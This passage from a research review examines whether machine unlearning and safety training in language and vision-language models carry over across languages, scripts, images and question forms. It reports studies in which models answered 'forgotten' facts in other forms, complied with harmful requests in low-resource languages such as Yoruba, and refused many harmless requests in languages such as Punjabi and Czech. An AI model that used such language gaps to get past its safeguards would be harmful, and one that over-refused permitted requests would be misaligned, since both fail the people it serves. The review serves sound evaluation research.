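The clearest evidence that script matters comes from changing it while keeping the language the same. Skow and colleagues made a model unlearn the genre in which an invented author writes, using questions in Latin letters. Before and after the unlearning, they asked for the genre in Hindi, writing the question in either Latin letters or Hindi script. Both versions sound the same when read aloud, and the answer was always in Hindi script. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.54 to less than 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when it was in Hindi script.

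Lizzo and Heck (2026) report a similar split in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed their test of forgetting in Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi script. Poor translation probably doesn't explain the difference, because bilingual reviewers accepted 96.5% of the sampled translations in Hindi script and 94.25% of those in Latin letters.

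Another proposed factor is how much text in a language the model was originally trained on. Lu and Koehn thought this explained most of the differences. Xiang and colleagues also conclude that unlearning spreads best from common languages such as English and Chinese. Their figures support this for English but hardly for Chinese. Unlearning in Chinese lowered the Turkish score by 17 points, less than unlearning in German did.

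Transfer is often stronger in one direction, but not always the one this theory predicts. In Shao and colleagues' experiment with gradient difference, unlearning in English removed almost everything in Bengali, while unlearning in Bengali left much of the English knowledge. In Farashah and colleagues' experiment, however, unlearning in Russian affected English more than the reverse, and they give an example in which unlearning in French did the same.

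The question in that example was which award an invented author had won, and the correct answer was the Prix Goncourt. After unlearning in English, the model made up an award when asked in English but gave the right one when asked in French. After unlearning in French, it gave a wrong answer in English, and in French it repeated a garbled version of the author's name over and over. Unlearning in French had evidently damaged more than this one fact, which may be why it also affected the answer in English.

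Lizzo and Heck found that forgetting generally spread better between languages in Llama 4 than in Llama 3. Most of the other experiments used models with 7 to 12 billion weights, which are small by current standards, so their exact figures may not hold for the largest models.

### How the answers are scored

Comparing the wording of a reply with the correct answer can hide knowledge. In the earlier study by Hwang and colleagues, Qwen2 replied in Chinese and scored zero on questions in English, German, Korean and Russian. When ChatGPT judged the content of the replies instead, Qwen2 scored 0.43 in English and German, 0.64 in Korean and 0.36 in Russian.

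Facts the model was supposed to keep had also scored about zero, which should have been a warning. Their content scores were 0.90 or higher. The content scores for the forgotten facts are multiples of 1/14, so the forget set probably had only 14 questions in each language. The gap between Korean and Russian would then be four questions.

Gradient ascent penalised the English answer, and Hwang and colleagues think the model switched to Chinese because giving the same answer in another language was an easy way to avoid the penalty. Llama 2, which had seen little text in other languages, did not switch. Llama 3.1 switched to Spanish when asked in English. In both models that switched, the new language was the one whose internal representations were most similar to those for English.

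Even when a reply is in the right language, comparing words is a crude test. On Xiang and colleagues' samples, it agreed with human readers only 62% to 68% of the time, compared with 94% to 96% for GPT-5 as a judge.

Farashah and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer, averaged over its pieces, instead of judging the model's replies. This average can make a large change look moderate. After unlearning in English, the average in Russian fell to 38% of its earlier value, which they call a moderate effect. But if an answer has ten pieces and the probability of each falls to 38% of its earlier value, the probability of producing the whole answer falls to about one sixteen-thousandth of what it was. The model might still give the same answer in different words, though.

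The test that Lizzo and Heck use is harder to interpret. It compares the unlearned model with one that never learned the facts, and the unlearned model passes if there is no clear difference between them (a *p*-value above 0.1). When facts were unlearned and tested in English on Llama 3, UNLEARN passed with 0.257, while NPO failed with 0.029 and gradient difference with about 10⁻²⁵. A method that fails in the language of unlearning provides only weak evidence about transfer to other languages.

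A model can also fail the test by forgetting too much, because the test compares it with a model that never learned the facts, and a broken model does not resemble one. This seems to have happened often. After unlearning in English by gradient difference, for example, Llama 3's score for general ability in Spanish dropped from 0.59 to 0.05, so its failure on the Spanish test is not evidence that it still had the facts in Spanish.

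### Unlearning in several languages

Developers can unlearn facts in several languages if one is not enough. After Qwen learned the facts in all five languages, unlearning them in English alone left its Chinese score at 92. Unlearning them in English, German and Russian left it at 32, although the unlearning still included no Chinese. Unlearning in all five languages left a score of at most about one point in any of them. Lizzo and Heck likewise found that unlearning in several languages together affected a left-out language more than unlearning in one did. In Hwang and colleagues' earlier study, unlearning in every language used to teach the facts also stopped the model from replying in the wrong language.

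However, developers often do not know in which languages a fact appeared in a model's training data, and translating every request into all the languages the model can process would take a lot of resources. Skow and colleagues found that using all languages also did more harm to the facts and abilities the model should keep, so they looked for small sets of languages that would affect as many others as possible. Combining the languages that worked best alone did not reliably produce the best set. Choosing languages by how similarly the model represents the same sentences in each reduced the knowledge remaining in other languages by 8% to 27%, compared with ignoring this similarity. Some of the knowledge was still accessible in the languages they had left out.

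## Facts unlearned in text and asked for with an image

A vision-language model takes in images as well as text, so a tester can ask it where Taylor Swift was born by giving her name or by showing her picture. Unlearning the fact by one of these routes often leaves it available by the other. But a wrong answer about a picture is harder to interpret than a wrong answer in a second language, because the model may not recognise what the picture shows.

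### How an image gets into a language model

A vision-language model first passes the picture to an image encoder, a separate network that divides it into small patches and produces a list of numbers for each. This information then has to get into a language model, which developers have often trained on text alone. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, compare three ways of doing this:

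- **Simple projection.** In LLaVA-1.5, a small network converts the list for each patch into the form that the language model uses for pieces of text. The language model then processes the patches as if they were extra words in front of the question.
- **Query module.** InstructBLIP has a module called a Q-Former between the encoder and the language model. It contains 32 learned queries, which collect information from the picture, so the language model receives 32 lists however detailed the picture is.
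- **Gated cross-attention.** IDEFICS does not put the picture among the words. Extra layers throughout the language model let the words draw on information from the picture, and adjustable gates control how much of it gets in.

Developers of some newer models, such as Gemma 3, train on images and text together from the start.

### Two paths to one fact

In all three designs, the same language model answers questions about names and about pictures. Yet a model that recognises Robin Williams in a photograph often recalls less about him than when it is given his name in text.

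Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, showed five models pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos. For each model, they kept only the subjects it could name, then asked for facts about them. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45% of the questions correctly when given the name but only 28% when given the picture. The gap was smallest for Qwen2-VL, at 48% and 43%. When asked for the spouse or parent of someone in a picture, the models often named the person in the picture instead, so they had recognised the person but failed to name the relative.

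Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, took the same precaution with 14 models, and 11 of them did worse with pictures than with names. They traced the problem in LLaVA models to the layer at which the subject is identified. A language model's early layers retrieve facts about a named person or thing, and later layers use those facts to produce the answer. LLaVA identifies who or what a picture shows only in its middle or late layers, after the layers that would normally retrieve the facts.

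To test this explanation, they took 100 questions that each LLaVA model got wrong from a picture but the original language model got right from a name. They copied the output of the language model's early layers into LLaVA while it processed the picture. This corrected about 35% of the errors, compared with 16% when they copied the output to random positions. The explanation is therefore probably right but incomplete, although the copied output may also have worked less well because training with images had changed the language model inside LLaVA.

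Cohen and colleagues also found that LLaVA recognises pictures late, but they think it fails because too few layers remain for recalling the fact. Under either explanation, writing the name first should help, since the model can then process it like any other text. When Venhoff and colleagues told the models to reason before answering, Pixtral-Large's score rose from 56% to 71% with pictures and only from 68% to 72% with names. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not improve.

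Not every model has this problem. Gemma-3-12B scored 40% whether it was given a name or a picture. Both it and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used much the same layers for names as for pictures. How much the two paths differ therefore depends on the model and its training.

When a model answers fewer questions correctly from pictures than from names, the gap is hard to interpret without checking whether the model recognizes what is pictured. *GraphSeer* (2026) reports that on two sets of questions, Qwen3.5-27B answered 8% and 14% correctly from names, and 6% and 11% from photographs. But it could name what was in the photograph only 35% and 47% of the time, so poor recognition alone could explain the difference.

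### Invented people taught by photograph or description

Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, controlled how a model learned each fact. They invented 100 people and generated photographs and written descriptions of each. They taught Gemma-3-4B the people's names from either the photographs or the descriptions, then tested it on new photographs and new descriptions. These tests resemble the clinical tests of naming by sight and naming from a description.

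The names carried over better from photographs to descriptions than the other way round. In one set of experiments, models that learned the names from photographs named everyone from a new photograph and 62% to 68% of the people from a new description. Models that learned them from descriptions named everyone from a new description but about 35% from a photograph.

The researchers found that gradient ascent did too much general damage, so they instead trained the model to give each person a different name. They then measured how far its accuracy on the original names fell, relative to its starting accuracy.

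| Taught with | Unlearned with | Naming from a description | Naming from a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Descriptions | Similar fall | Similar fall |
| Photographs | Photographs | Similar fall | Similar fall |
| Photographs | Descriptions | Large fall | Small fall |
| Descriptions | Photographs | Smaller fall | Larger fall |

Unlearning affected both routes about equally when it used the same kind of material that had taught the model the name. Otherwise, it mainly affected the route used for unlearning and had less effect on the route used for learning. Xiang and colleagues found something similar with languages.

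The falls are relative to starting accuracy. A model taught with descriptions could initially name only about a third of the people from photographs, so even a large relative fall there is a small absolute loss. It is also unclear from this method whether the old name is gone or a newer one is just stronger.

### Real facts, unlearned and tested both ways

Developers usually want to remove facts that a model learned in its original training, and those seem harder to unlearn. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* that a model's scores fell much more slowly for real faces and landmarks than for invented ones it had just learned. They also found that testing a model on the pictures used for unlearning can exaggerate how much it has forgotten, because it may still answer correctly about new pictures of the same thing.

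The UNLINK-VL benchmark deals with both problems. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose 250 real people, places, films and other subjects that the models could identify from both a name and a picture. They collected facts about each subject from the Wikidata database and wrote each question twice, once with the subject's name and once with a picture. They used one picture of each subject for unlearning and another for testing.

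They compared gradient ascent, DPO, NPO and refusal training, which teaches the model to give replies such as "I don't know". In their version of DPO, the preferred reply was a false statement about the subject, not a refusal. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the facts to be forgotten when they trained all the weights of Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Method | Unlearned in text, asked in text | Unlearned in text, asked with image | Unlearned with images, asked with image | Unlearned with images, asked in text |
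|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1 | 74.2 | 52.4 | 66.8 |
| DPO | 58.9 | 75.8 | 56.0 | 68.4 |
| NPO | 49.8 | 71.0 | 45.2 | 62.9 |
| Refusal training | 52.9 | 72.6 | 48.8 | 64.3 |

No method removed even half of the knowledge, as measured in the format used for unlearning (text or images). NPO came closest. Unlearning in text with NPO lowered the text score by 41% of its original value but the image score by only 14%. Unlearning with images lowered the image score by 45% and the text score by 26%. With every method, unlearning carried over better from images to text than from text to images.

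Most of the apparent transfer from text to images may be general damage, because scores also fell on facts the model should have kept. After unlearning in text with NPO, the score on image questions fell by 11.6 points for the facts to be forgotten and by 11.9 points for those to be kept. With gradient ascent, it fell by 8.4 and 17.0 points, respectively. By contrast, unlearning with images using NPO lowered the text score by 22.2 points for the facts to be forgotten and by 12.5 points for those to be kept, so at least some of that forgetting was selective.

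The researchers also tried LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. It removed less but did less damage, and unlearning with images still carried over to text better than unlearning in text did to images. The same was true of Qwen3-VL-32B, which they trained only with LoRA. NPO in text lowered that model's text score from 88.0 to 66.5 but its image score only from 85.9 to 78.8.

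In one example, the researchers used NPO in text to make the 8B model unlearn Taylor Swift's birthplace. The model said it did not know the exact location when asked about her by name, but gave the correct answer, West Reading, when shown her picture. After refusal training, it said "I do not know" in both cases.

This asymmetry is the opposite of what we would expect if a model answers an image question by first identifying the subject and then recalling the fact as it would from a name. Unlearning in text should then disrupt recall for both text and image questions, while unlearning with images might disrupt only the model's ability to identify the subject from an image. In LLaVA, pictures bypass the early layers that retrieve facts about a name, so training on text might miss the path that pictures use. This explanation is doubtful for the models tested here, because an earlier relative,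 Qwen2.5-VL-7B, used those layers for pictures too.

### Harmful answers in three designs

Balaji and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry when they trained three models, one of each design, to stop giving harmful answers. After unlearning in text, all three gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of requests that used images. Unlearning with images worked well for other image requests but carried over less reliably to text.

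They used 72 text requests on the same harmful subjects. They judged the replies with a safety classifier that checked for harmful content and a simpler test that counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase.

| Model | Design | Harmful according to the classifier | No phrase of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Simple projection | 13.9% | 40.3% |
| IDEFICS | Gated cross-attention | 9.7% | Over 30% |
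| InstructBLIP | Query module | 2.8% | About 3% |

The simpler test also counts nonsense as harmful, and LLaVA produced a lot of nonsense, so the classifier is probably more reliable. It labeled ten, seven and two answers from the three models as harmful, which is not much evidence for ranking the designs.

Balaji and colleagues think unlearning carried over best in InstructBLIP because all visual information has to pass through its 32 queries. They suggest that IDEFICS spreads the connections between images and text over many layers, which dilutes the effect of training. The explanation remains a guess because they tested only one model of each design, and the models also differed in their image encoders and earlier training. In these experiments they also trained only the language model, not the Q-Former.

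They also reduced the remaining harmful answers by training only the parts of the model that most affected the other kind of request. By the classifier's count, LLaVA's harmful answers to text fell from ten to one, and the other two models' fell to zero. But changing how text was presented could bring back behaviour that ordinary unlearning had suppressed.

The results are compatible with those from UNLINK-VL because the two studies measured different things. Balaji and colleagues trained their models to refuse a broad class of requests, and a model may be able to recognize a dangerous request in either text or an image. The 250 celebrities, places and films in UNLINK-VL have no comparable feature that marks them as forbidden, so refusal training had to work subject by subject. Balaji and colleagues also used different training data and tests for each direction, which may explain part of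 the asymmetry.

*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2024), an earlier benchmark using invented people, had already found that forgetting was inconsistent between text and image questions when the method ignored the difference between them. The later studies also found this inconsistency, but there is no general rule about which direction works better.

### Three failures that look alike

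A model shown a picture of Taylor Swift may fail to say where she was born for at least three reasons. It may not recognise her, it may recognise her but fail to recall her birthplace, or it may recall her birthplace, West Reading, but give another reply, such as "I do not know".

The first failure resembles associative visual agnosia. The second can look like optic aphasia but is closer to the reverse, because LLaVA can name someone in a photograph but not then recall facts about them. The third could resemble optic aphasia if the model failed to say the name.

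The difference affects how researchers should test recognition. They usually ask the model to name what is in the picture, but a patient with optic aphasia cannot do this and would seem to have agnosia. Likewise, a model that could no longer name Swift from her picture might still be able to match two photographs of her or choose her occupation from a list.

Several tests together could separate the three failures, assuming that the model can still recall the fact when given the name:

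| Test | Not recognised | Recognised but not recalled | Recalled but not said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether two new photographs show the same person | Fails | Works | Works |
| State the fact from the picture | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| State the fact from the picture and the name | Works | Works | May fail |
| Choose the fact from a list after seeing the picture | Guesses | Guesses | May work |

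The test in the first row is imperfect because a model might match two photographs by appearance without knowing who the person is. Clinicians also use tests of meaning for this reason.

Cohen and Venhoff and their colleagues separated the first two failures by excluding everything the model could not name, but they did not study unlearning. Wen and colleagues did something similar in a separate experiment without unlearning. Their model learned names from photographs and an arbitrary favourite number for each name. It then named everyone by sight and gave the right number for 99% of the names, but when shown only a photograph, it gave the right number 65% of the time. It therefore recognised some people whose numbers it could not recall. Their unlearning experiment tested only names, so it cannot show whether the model failed to recognise a person or failed to recall a fact about them.

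Liu and colleagues checked recognition before unlearning but not afterwards, so a model that fails an image question may have stopped recognising the subject. Lost recognition cannot explain the lower text scores after unlearning with images, because the text questions included the subject's name. A model that answers correctly from a new picture must have completed all three steps, including recognition, unless it guessed.

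Chew and colleagues compared text and image questions about 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. One unlearning method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal representation of the material to be unlearned. On multiple-choice questions about that material, RMU lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's image score from 88.8 to 2.5 but its text score only from 86.3 to 83.9. The image score for material meant to be retained stayed at 84.3, so the model had not lost its general ability to answer questions about images.

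They conclude that the model no longer recognised the things in the pictures but still knew all about them. The text scores support the claim that it kept the knowledge. But a model that merely failed to recognise the pictures could still guess, so a score of 2.5 suggests that this one was avoiding the right answer or not giving a usable one. The result shows a clear loss by one route, but not that the loss was in recognition.

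Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, come closest to a clinical examination. They taught models about 60 invented people from text, faces, fingerprints and documents, then made them unlearn five of those people. They tested separately whether the models could give facts about a person, identify the person, and tell whether two pieces of evidence, such as two photographs, belonged to the same person. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's scores after unlearning with a method that changed only selected weights in its language part. The last column gives the share retained, with the untaught model's score as the baseline.

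| Test | Untaught | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the person | 8.1 | 98.6 | 14.3 | 0.07 |
| Who the person is | 13.6 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 0.11 |
| Whether two observations match | 0.0 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 1.19 |

The matching scores are weak evidence that the model still recognised people whom it could no longer identify or describe, because the right answer was always yes and a model that said yes to everything would score 100. In the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, the same method raised the matching score from 42.5 to 92.5 for the people to be forgotten, but also from 34.1 to 73.6 for the others, which suggests that the model had become more likely to say yes in general. The 8B model's score for the others fell, so a greater tendency to say yes does not explain its result. A fair test would include pairs that do not match.

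Another of their comparisons is better evidence that something survived. They took facts that the 8B model could originally recall when given the person and could also use to identify that person. After unlearning, it could recall only 4% of these facts, but it could still identify the person from 60% of them. So the low recall score did not mean that the connection between person and fact was gone.

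Sun and colleagues' main score for facts combines questions that used a name with questions that used an image of a face or fingerprint, so it cannot show whether the model failed on the image questions in particular. None of these unlearning studies reports separate scores for all three steps.

The third failure is easiest to identify when researchers build it in deliberately. In *Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models*, Bhaila, Komanduri and colleagues (2025) left all the vision-language model's weights unchanged and added two small networks. The first detects photographs of people who have asked for their health or criminal records to be removed. The second alters parts of the image's representation so that the model refuses questions about those records but still answers other questions about the same person. Since the weights are unchanged, the model must still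 hold the facts. The added networks work only on images, so they give no protection against a question that uses only the person's name.

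## Unlearning and safety training that hold only in the form in which they were taught

A model can also stop giving a fact in response to one form of question but still give it in response to another, even in the same language and medium. Developers usually train a model to unlearn a fact with one kind of example, such as questions with short answers, but users can ask about it in many other ways.

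### One fact, three forms

Take the fact that the novelist Stephen King was born in 1947. A tester can ask for it in at least three forms.

| Form | Prompt | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | When was Stephen King born? | 1947 |
| Sentence to complete | Stephen King was born in the year ___ | 1947 |
| Multiple choice | When was Stephen King born? A: 1947, B: 1952, C: 1958, D: 1963 | A |

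Someone who had forgotten the year would fail all three, apart from lucky guesses at the last.

Suppose a developer trains a model to reply "I don't know" to the open question. The loss depends only on how probable certain replies are after certain prompts. Training can lower it by changing the information the model stores about King or by teaching the model a narrow habit of saying "I don't know" to short questions about him, and the loss doesn't favour the first change over the second. If the model has only learned the habit, it may still complete the sentence correctly, because the sentence doesn't look like a question.

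The developer could instead use gradient ascent on ordinary text about King, which makes "1947" less probable after his name. This should affect both the open question and the sentence, since both require the model to produce "1947". But the correct answer to the multiple-choice question is "A", which the training never made less probable. The model may still associate King with 1947, find 1947 among the options and answer "A".

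### How much the form matters

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested these possibilities with 200 famous people whom the models knew from their original training. They used ordinary text for gradient ascent and NPO, and questions with answers for refusal training and DPO. They tested the three forms above and a fourth, in which the model had to spell out its answer one character at a time and so produce it in different tokens. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that Llama-3-8B gave to the correct answer about the people it was supposed to forget.

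| Method | Open question | Sentence to complete | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 46.1 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 42.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5 | 39.5 | 57.2 | 36.3 |
| NPO | 24.5 | 36.1 | 57.5 | 35.1 |
| Refusal training | 19.3 | 51.1 | 67.4 | 34.3 |
| DPO | 23.5 | 56.3 | 68.3 | 37.5 |

The two methods that used questions and answers worked best on open questions, less well on sentences and hardly at all on multiple choice. The two that used ordinary text worked about equally well on open questions and sentences, but less well when the answer required other tokens.

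Guessing raises multiple-choice scores, so knowledge tested that way looks more resistant to unlearning than it is. If the questions had four options, correcting for guessing puts the share of knowledge retained after gradient ascent at 0.69 on multiple choice and 0.58 on open questions, a modest gap. After refusal training, the corrected shares are 0.91 and 0.42, a gap that guessing cannot explain.

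Refusal training had mostly taught the model to refuse a certain kind of question, no matter whom it was about. On open questions, the probability of a correct answer fell by 58% for the facts the model was supposed to forget and by 48% for the facts it was supposed to keep. On multiple choice, both fell by only 5% or 6%.

Ye and colleagues also propose a method that edits the weights so that the model treats one person as another, for instance King as Donald Trump. On Llama it beat the other four methods in every form and did little harm to the facts to be kept. But its effect still depended on form. It lowered the probability of the right answer by 71% for open questions and only 25% for multiple choice.

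### Claims, options and scoring

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) found a sharper split in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* They took claims from scientific papers in a model's original training data and wrote several questions about each, including true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions. They then divided the questions into two sets and used only the first for unlearning. For computer science claims, unlearning with gradient difference lowered OLMo-3-7B's score on the first set from 94% to 58%. Its score on the second set, which asked about the same claims, fell from 89% to 88%.

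The clearest exception was Llama-3-8B after unlearning with a version of NPO that also trains on the retain set. Its scores on both sets of questions fell steeply for claims from retracted papers. They fell steeply for medical claims too, where training on the first set lowered scores from 72% to 27% on that set and from 56% to 15% on the second. The model still did well on the medical retain set, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 65% to 47%. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore be general damage to the model.

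Knowledge sometimes survives in a model's written answers when it no longer shows in multiple choice. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve methods for removing hazardous biological knowledge. After NPO or RMU, the model chose the right option 27% or 28% of the time, little better than guessing. But when it wrote its own answers, 16% contained the correct content after RMU, compared with 2% after NPO and 70% before unlearning. Multiple-choice questions alone would not have revealed this difference. NPO's low figure is weaker evidence of removal than it seems, because after NPO the model often wrote nonsense and had lost much of its ability to follow instructions.

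Even the order of the options in a multiple-choice question can affect whether a model gives an answer it was trained to unlearn. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) re-asked questions that a vision-language model got wrong after unlearning, with the same options in other orders. On one benchmark, the model answered 25% of them correctly in every new order. A model that had never learned the answers did so for 6%, so most of the recovered answers were not luck or inference. On a second benchmark, the figures were not really different, at 9% and 7%.

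The scoring method can also change the result. On a multiple-choice test, a program can take the model's answer to be either the option letter or the option text to which the model assigns the highest probability. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that further training returned unlearned models' scores to their original level when the program scored letters, but not when it scored text.

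How much a model forgets also depends on what it learned earlier and in what order. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes six copies of Llama-3.2-3B that learned the same three types of response in different orders. The researchers then made each copy unlearn one response. In four copies only that response became less probable, but in the other two a response with a similar meaning did too. A developer therefore cannot tell from the unlearning method alone whether a model has lost the content or only one wording of it.

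An obvious remedy is to train on more forms. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) recommends paraphrasing the forget set in varied ways before unlearning. *DUET* (2026) reports that a method worked better against requests to continue a passage when its training examples were passages instead of questions. Both approaches help with the forms developers anticipate, but users may try others.

### Abilities that came back in another language

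In 2023, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan offered an explanation for losses of this kind in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. They studied ordinary fine-tuning, which often makes a model worse at things it could do before. For example, language models can continue a pattern after seeing a few examples in a prompt. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions do this less reliably if the last item looks like an instruction, because they tend to obey it. When Kotha and colleagues translated the prompts into other languages, the models went back to continuing the pattern more often, so the ability had evidently survived.

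Kotha and colleagues think that a model implicitly infers which task it faces and then carries out that task. In a simplified case with two tasks,

output = *q* × (answer to the new task) + (1 − *q*) × (answer to the old task)

where *q* is how probable the model considers it that the prompt belongs to the task it was fine-tuned on. Fine-tuning raises *q* for prompts that resemble its examples, and may do so even for prompts that really belong to the old task. The model then gives the wrong kind of answer although it can still do the old task. Since most fine-tuning examples are in English, a prompt in another language resembles them less and *q* stays lower.

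They tested the idea on a small network that learned to predict numbers from two families of mathematical problems. Fine-tuning on one family made the network worse at the other, mainly on problems that could have come from either. When they multiplied the numbers in a problem by a constant, the problem no longer looked like one from the fine-tuning family, and the network regained some of its lost accuracy.

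This explanation fits refusal training in Ye and colleagues' experiment well. The model seems to have treated open questions as a task that called for refusal, and multiple choice as a different task. The explanation fits gradient ascent less well, because the result there depended on which tokens the answer needed as well as how the question looked.

Later work supports the claim that much apparent forgetting is a failure to use surviving knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. After brief practice on half of the old questions, its accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%. The same practice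 still restored accuracy to 96% when given at the end of the training on new people. The practice questions did not contain the test answers, so the model must have kept those facts.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case in which old facts came back without any practice. The answers to the new facts came from a different pool than the old answers, for example different cities. Early in training, the model's internal representations of all the old facts shifted together towards the new pool, and recall collapsed. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, much of this shift reversed and the old facts partly returned. Subtracting the shift eliminated the collapse.

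So the model faced the same task but was biased towards the wrong set of answers, whereas in Kotha and colleagues' account it confuses one task with another. However, when Palit and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had learned from real text, the old facts returned if the new ones were about invented people, but not if they were about real products.

In both experiments some knowledge was also lost, but more slowly. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped producing French well before step 100, but its internal representations still distinguished French sentences from the same words in random order until about step 100. If French examples came back during that period, the model recovered the language immediately. With more training, this distinction faded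 and the model relearned French much more slowly. They found the same with English and Turkish. Whether a lost ability can return quickly therefore depends partly on how long the fine-tuning lasted.

An apparent loss can also come from how a model is tested. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), all 12 versions of a model fine-tuned to reason in Greek lost about three points on a test of common sense. The researchers traced this drop, which looked like ordinary forgetting, to the way they had obtained the answers.

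### How far refusals carry over from English

Safety training does not aim to remove knowledge, so the question is whether the model refuses a harmful request in every form. Kotha and colleagues' account predicts that refusals taught mainly in English will be weaker in other languages, where a harmful request looks less like the training examples.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, gave three models 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. The models complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of the requests in English, only slightly more in Spanish and Italian, 8% to 29% in Korean, and 57% to 83% in Yoruba, a West African language that is rare in training data.

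Wang and colleagues also compared the models' refusal directions across languages. A refusal direction is the average difference between a model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests. The directions for different languages were nearly parallel. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma-2-9B reduced its compliance to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The models therefore seem to use one refusal mechanism for many languages.

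Wang and colleagues think the weak point is recognising that a request is harmful. They measured how cleanly harmful and harmless requests separate inside the model, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. Their explanation is plausible in general, but the measure does not predict how often the model refuses in each language. German had the lowest of the five scores they report for Llama, yet the model complied with only 3.5% of the German requests. Yoruba scored higher, at 0.32, and the model complied with 83% of the requests.

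Government institutes from several countries found smaller gaps in a joint test. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages and had people who knew each language judge the replies. On average, 85% of one model's replies and 74% of the other's were acceptable, and every language came within about 10 to 15 points of English. The shortfall affected Japanese and Mandarin as well as less common languages such as Kiswahili. Safeguards were weakest against requests that disguise their purpose or try to override the model's instructions, especially outside English.

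The models handled requests for private information less safely in English than in the safest other language, by about 8 and 14 points. The English replies often began with a warning and then gave the information anyway. The institutes tested only some of the requests in Cantonese, where unacceptable replies were about as common as in English. The institutes ran each test only once and translated the requests from other languages, so small differences may mean little.

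Newer models can be much more consistent. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in all nine combinations of languages tested. The evidence for less common languages is still worrying but harder to interpret. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports low refusal rates for unsafe requests in most of the ten African languages tested, and higher rates for the same requests in English. But when the researchers used their own program to classify the replies, they counted more refusals in the African languages, possibly because the first program could not process the longer texts in full.

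Automatic judges are a problem across this field because their errors can be as large as the gaps between languages that researchers are trying to measure. In the institutes' test, the judging model's ratings differed from human ratings on 19% of Japanese replies and 15% of Telugu ones, and it often accepted a reply because it opened with a warning. Wang and colleagues used an automatic judge that was given translations, so their exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but errors of this size could not explain the difference between English and Yoruba.

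Models can also refuse harmless requests. *IndicSafe* (2026) found that Mistral-7B refused 62% of harmless requests in Punjabi. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Olmo was given versions of the same harmless requests, worded to resemble harmful ones, and refused 10% in Chinese and 48% in Czech. A model that often refuses in some language may therefore not have learned to recognise harm in it. The problem seems small for ordinary medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused 2% of them in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, and GPT-5.4 refused almost none in any of nine languages.

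Safety training in many languages can reduce these unnecessary refusals, even in languages it leaves out. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Llama's rate of such refusals in Basque fell from 22% to 5% after this training, and that of another model, Apertus, fell from 22% to zero, although the training included no Basque.

Carrying refusals over exactly from English would not always be right, however. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out that what a model should refuse can vary with culture and law. For example, the institutes used a request that involved copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* to test whether the models would help to violate copyright, but the Canadian evaluators noted that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

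## Suppression and damage: where the comparison with brain lesions fails

A patient who can name a hammer by touch but not by sight has an access failure, and so does a model that can state a fact in Chinese but no longer in English. Damage can cause an access failure without any suppression, so the model's failure in English does not show that the fact is merely suppressed. In optic aphasia, the patient still has the word "hammer" and nothing is suppressing it, but on most theories a stroke has destroyed connections that she needs to get to it from sight.

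Whether the problem lies in the store of knowledge or in a route to it is therefore a separate question from whether damage or suppression causes it. Damage destroys part of the store or of a connection to it. Suppression leaves both in place but prevents the answer from being produced.

| | Damage | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Store | In semantic dementia, the tissue that holds the knowledge wastes away | In refractory access disorders, knowledge becomes unavailable for a while after use |
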